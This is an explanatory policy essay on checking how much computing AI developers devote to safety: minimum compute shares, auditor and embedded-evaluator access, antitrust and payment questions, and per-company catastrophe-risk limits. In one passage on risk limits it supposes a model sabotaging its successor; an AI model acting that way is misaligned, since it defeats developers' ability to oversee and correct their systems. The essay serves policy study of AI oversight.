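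The AI Futures Project would set the minimum at around 5% at first, low enough that little harm would follow if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. It would raise the minimum once the requirement was producing safety research without advancing capabilities much. However, India's spending rule suggests that companies already above a legal minimum may cut back towards it, so starting low is also risky.

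In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, and their colleagues look for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out not to be dangerous. Logging compute would probably pass this test, but a 25% minimum would be an expensive mistake if the danger never appeared. This is one argument for starting the logs first and legislating only a minimum that takes effect once a capability threshold is reached.

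### Evaluators inside the company

A published share can be trusted only as far as auditors have the access to check it. The AI Futures Project distinguishes several levels of access. Auditors may have only public documents, or they may be able to send the company questions. With more access, they could see what an ordinary employee sees, have a permanent place inside the company, or measure the computing directly, for example with devices that monitor the network in a data centre. Such devices would make it harder to hide a large computing job, but they couldn't show whether the job was intended to make a model safer.

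Embedded evaluators could find that out by reading the code and talking to the researcher. They were the first step in Amodei's September 2026 plan for slowing the industry. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes him as wanting organisations such as METR to have continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems, training and safety practices. With continuing access, an evaluator could see a cut in January that someone visiting only in August would miss.

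An evaluator with access to a company's training and safety practices doesn't automatically get to see its budget. To check safety resources, the evaluator would need to see both granted and refused requests for chips, the last few quarterly allocations, and the rule the company used to classify its work. The evaluator would also need permission to publish the share of resources that went to safety, even if it was embarrassing. A company is most likely to agree to these terms before it knows what that share will be.

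Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn that companies that agree to slow down could face antitrust claims, because competitors would be jointly restricting output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A company that independently decides to invite evaluators in runs much less of that risk. The risk could return if one organisation worked inside several developers and carried information between them, so the evaluators would need separate teams or strict rules about what they pass on. Contracts would also have to settle problems with trade secrets and liability.

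Nobody has settled who should choose and pay the evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it would be hard to audit a whole industry without payment from developers. The AI Futures Project mentions having the government approve evaluators, as official bodies approve the organisations that inspect ships or accredit colleges. This would make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient evaluator, provided the government didn't approve too many lenient ones.

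### Counting resources or judging risk

Even if everyone could see how much compute each developer gave to safety, one that gave 10% might still be more dangerous than one that gave 3%, because its safety research was poor or its models were harder to control. The AI Futures Project accepts that compute shares are an imperfect proxy for risk and would prefer regulation to eventually limit the risk itself. Under its proposal, several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over the coming months, and the company would have to stay below a limit.

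The AI Futures Project's example limit is roughly a 1% risk of catastrophe per company per month. For three companies over 18 months, that adds up to about a 42% chance of catastrophe (1 − 0.99^54). The AI Futures Project calls this enormously high and compares it with the standard for airliners, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. It proposes the limit anyway because it thinks developing AI at full speed would be even more dangerous.

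A risk limit gives companies credit for safety measures that a compute share misses. A company that switched to a safer but less efficient way of building models might use no extra safety compute, and one that caught a model sabotaging its successor could reduce the risk most by withdrawing that model. According to the AI Futures Project's analysis, a constant compute share also provides most of its extra time early, when models are less dangerous and time is worth less.

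However, a risk estimate of 1% a month is a judgement that a company can lobby against and a government can abuse. Officials who disliked a developer could pressure assessors to find it too risky, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. A compute minimum applies to every company alike, and a breach leaves records. For the same reason, a safety share is more useful for checking a promise than for measuring danger. An auditor with the logs can establish that a team received 5% of the compute when the company had promised it 20%, even if nobody can agree on how much the other 15 percentage points would have improved safety.
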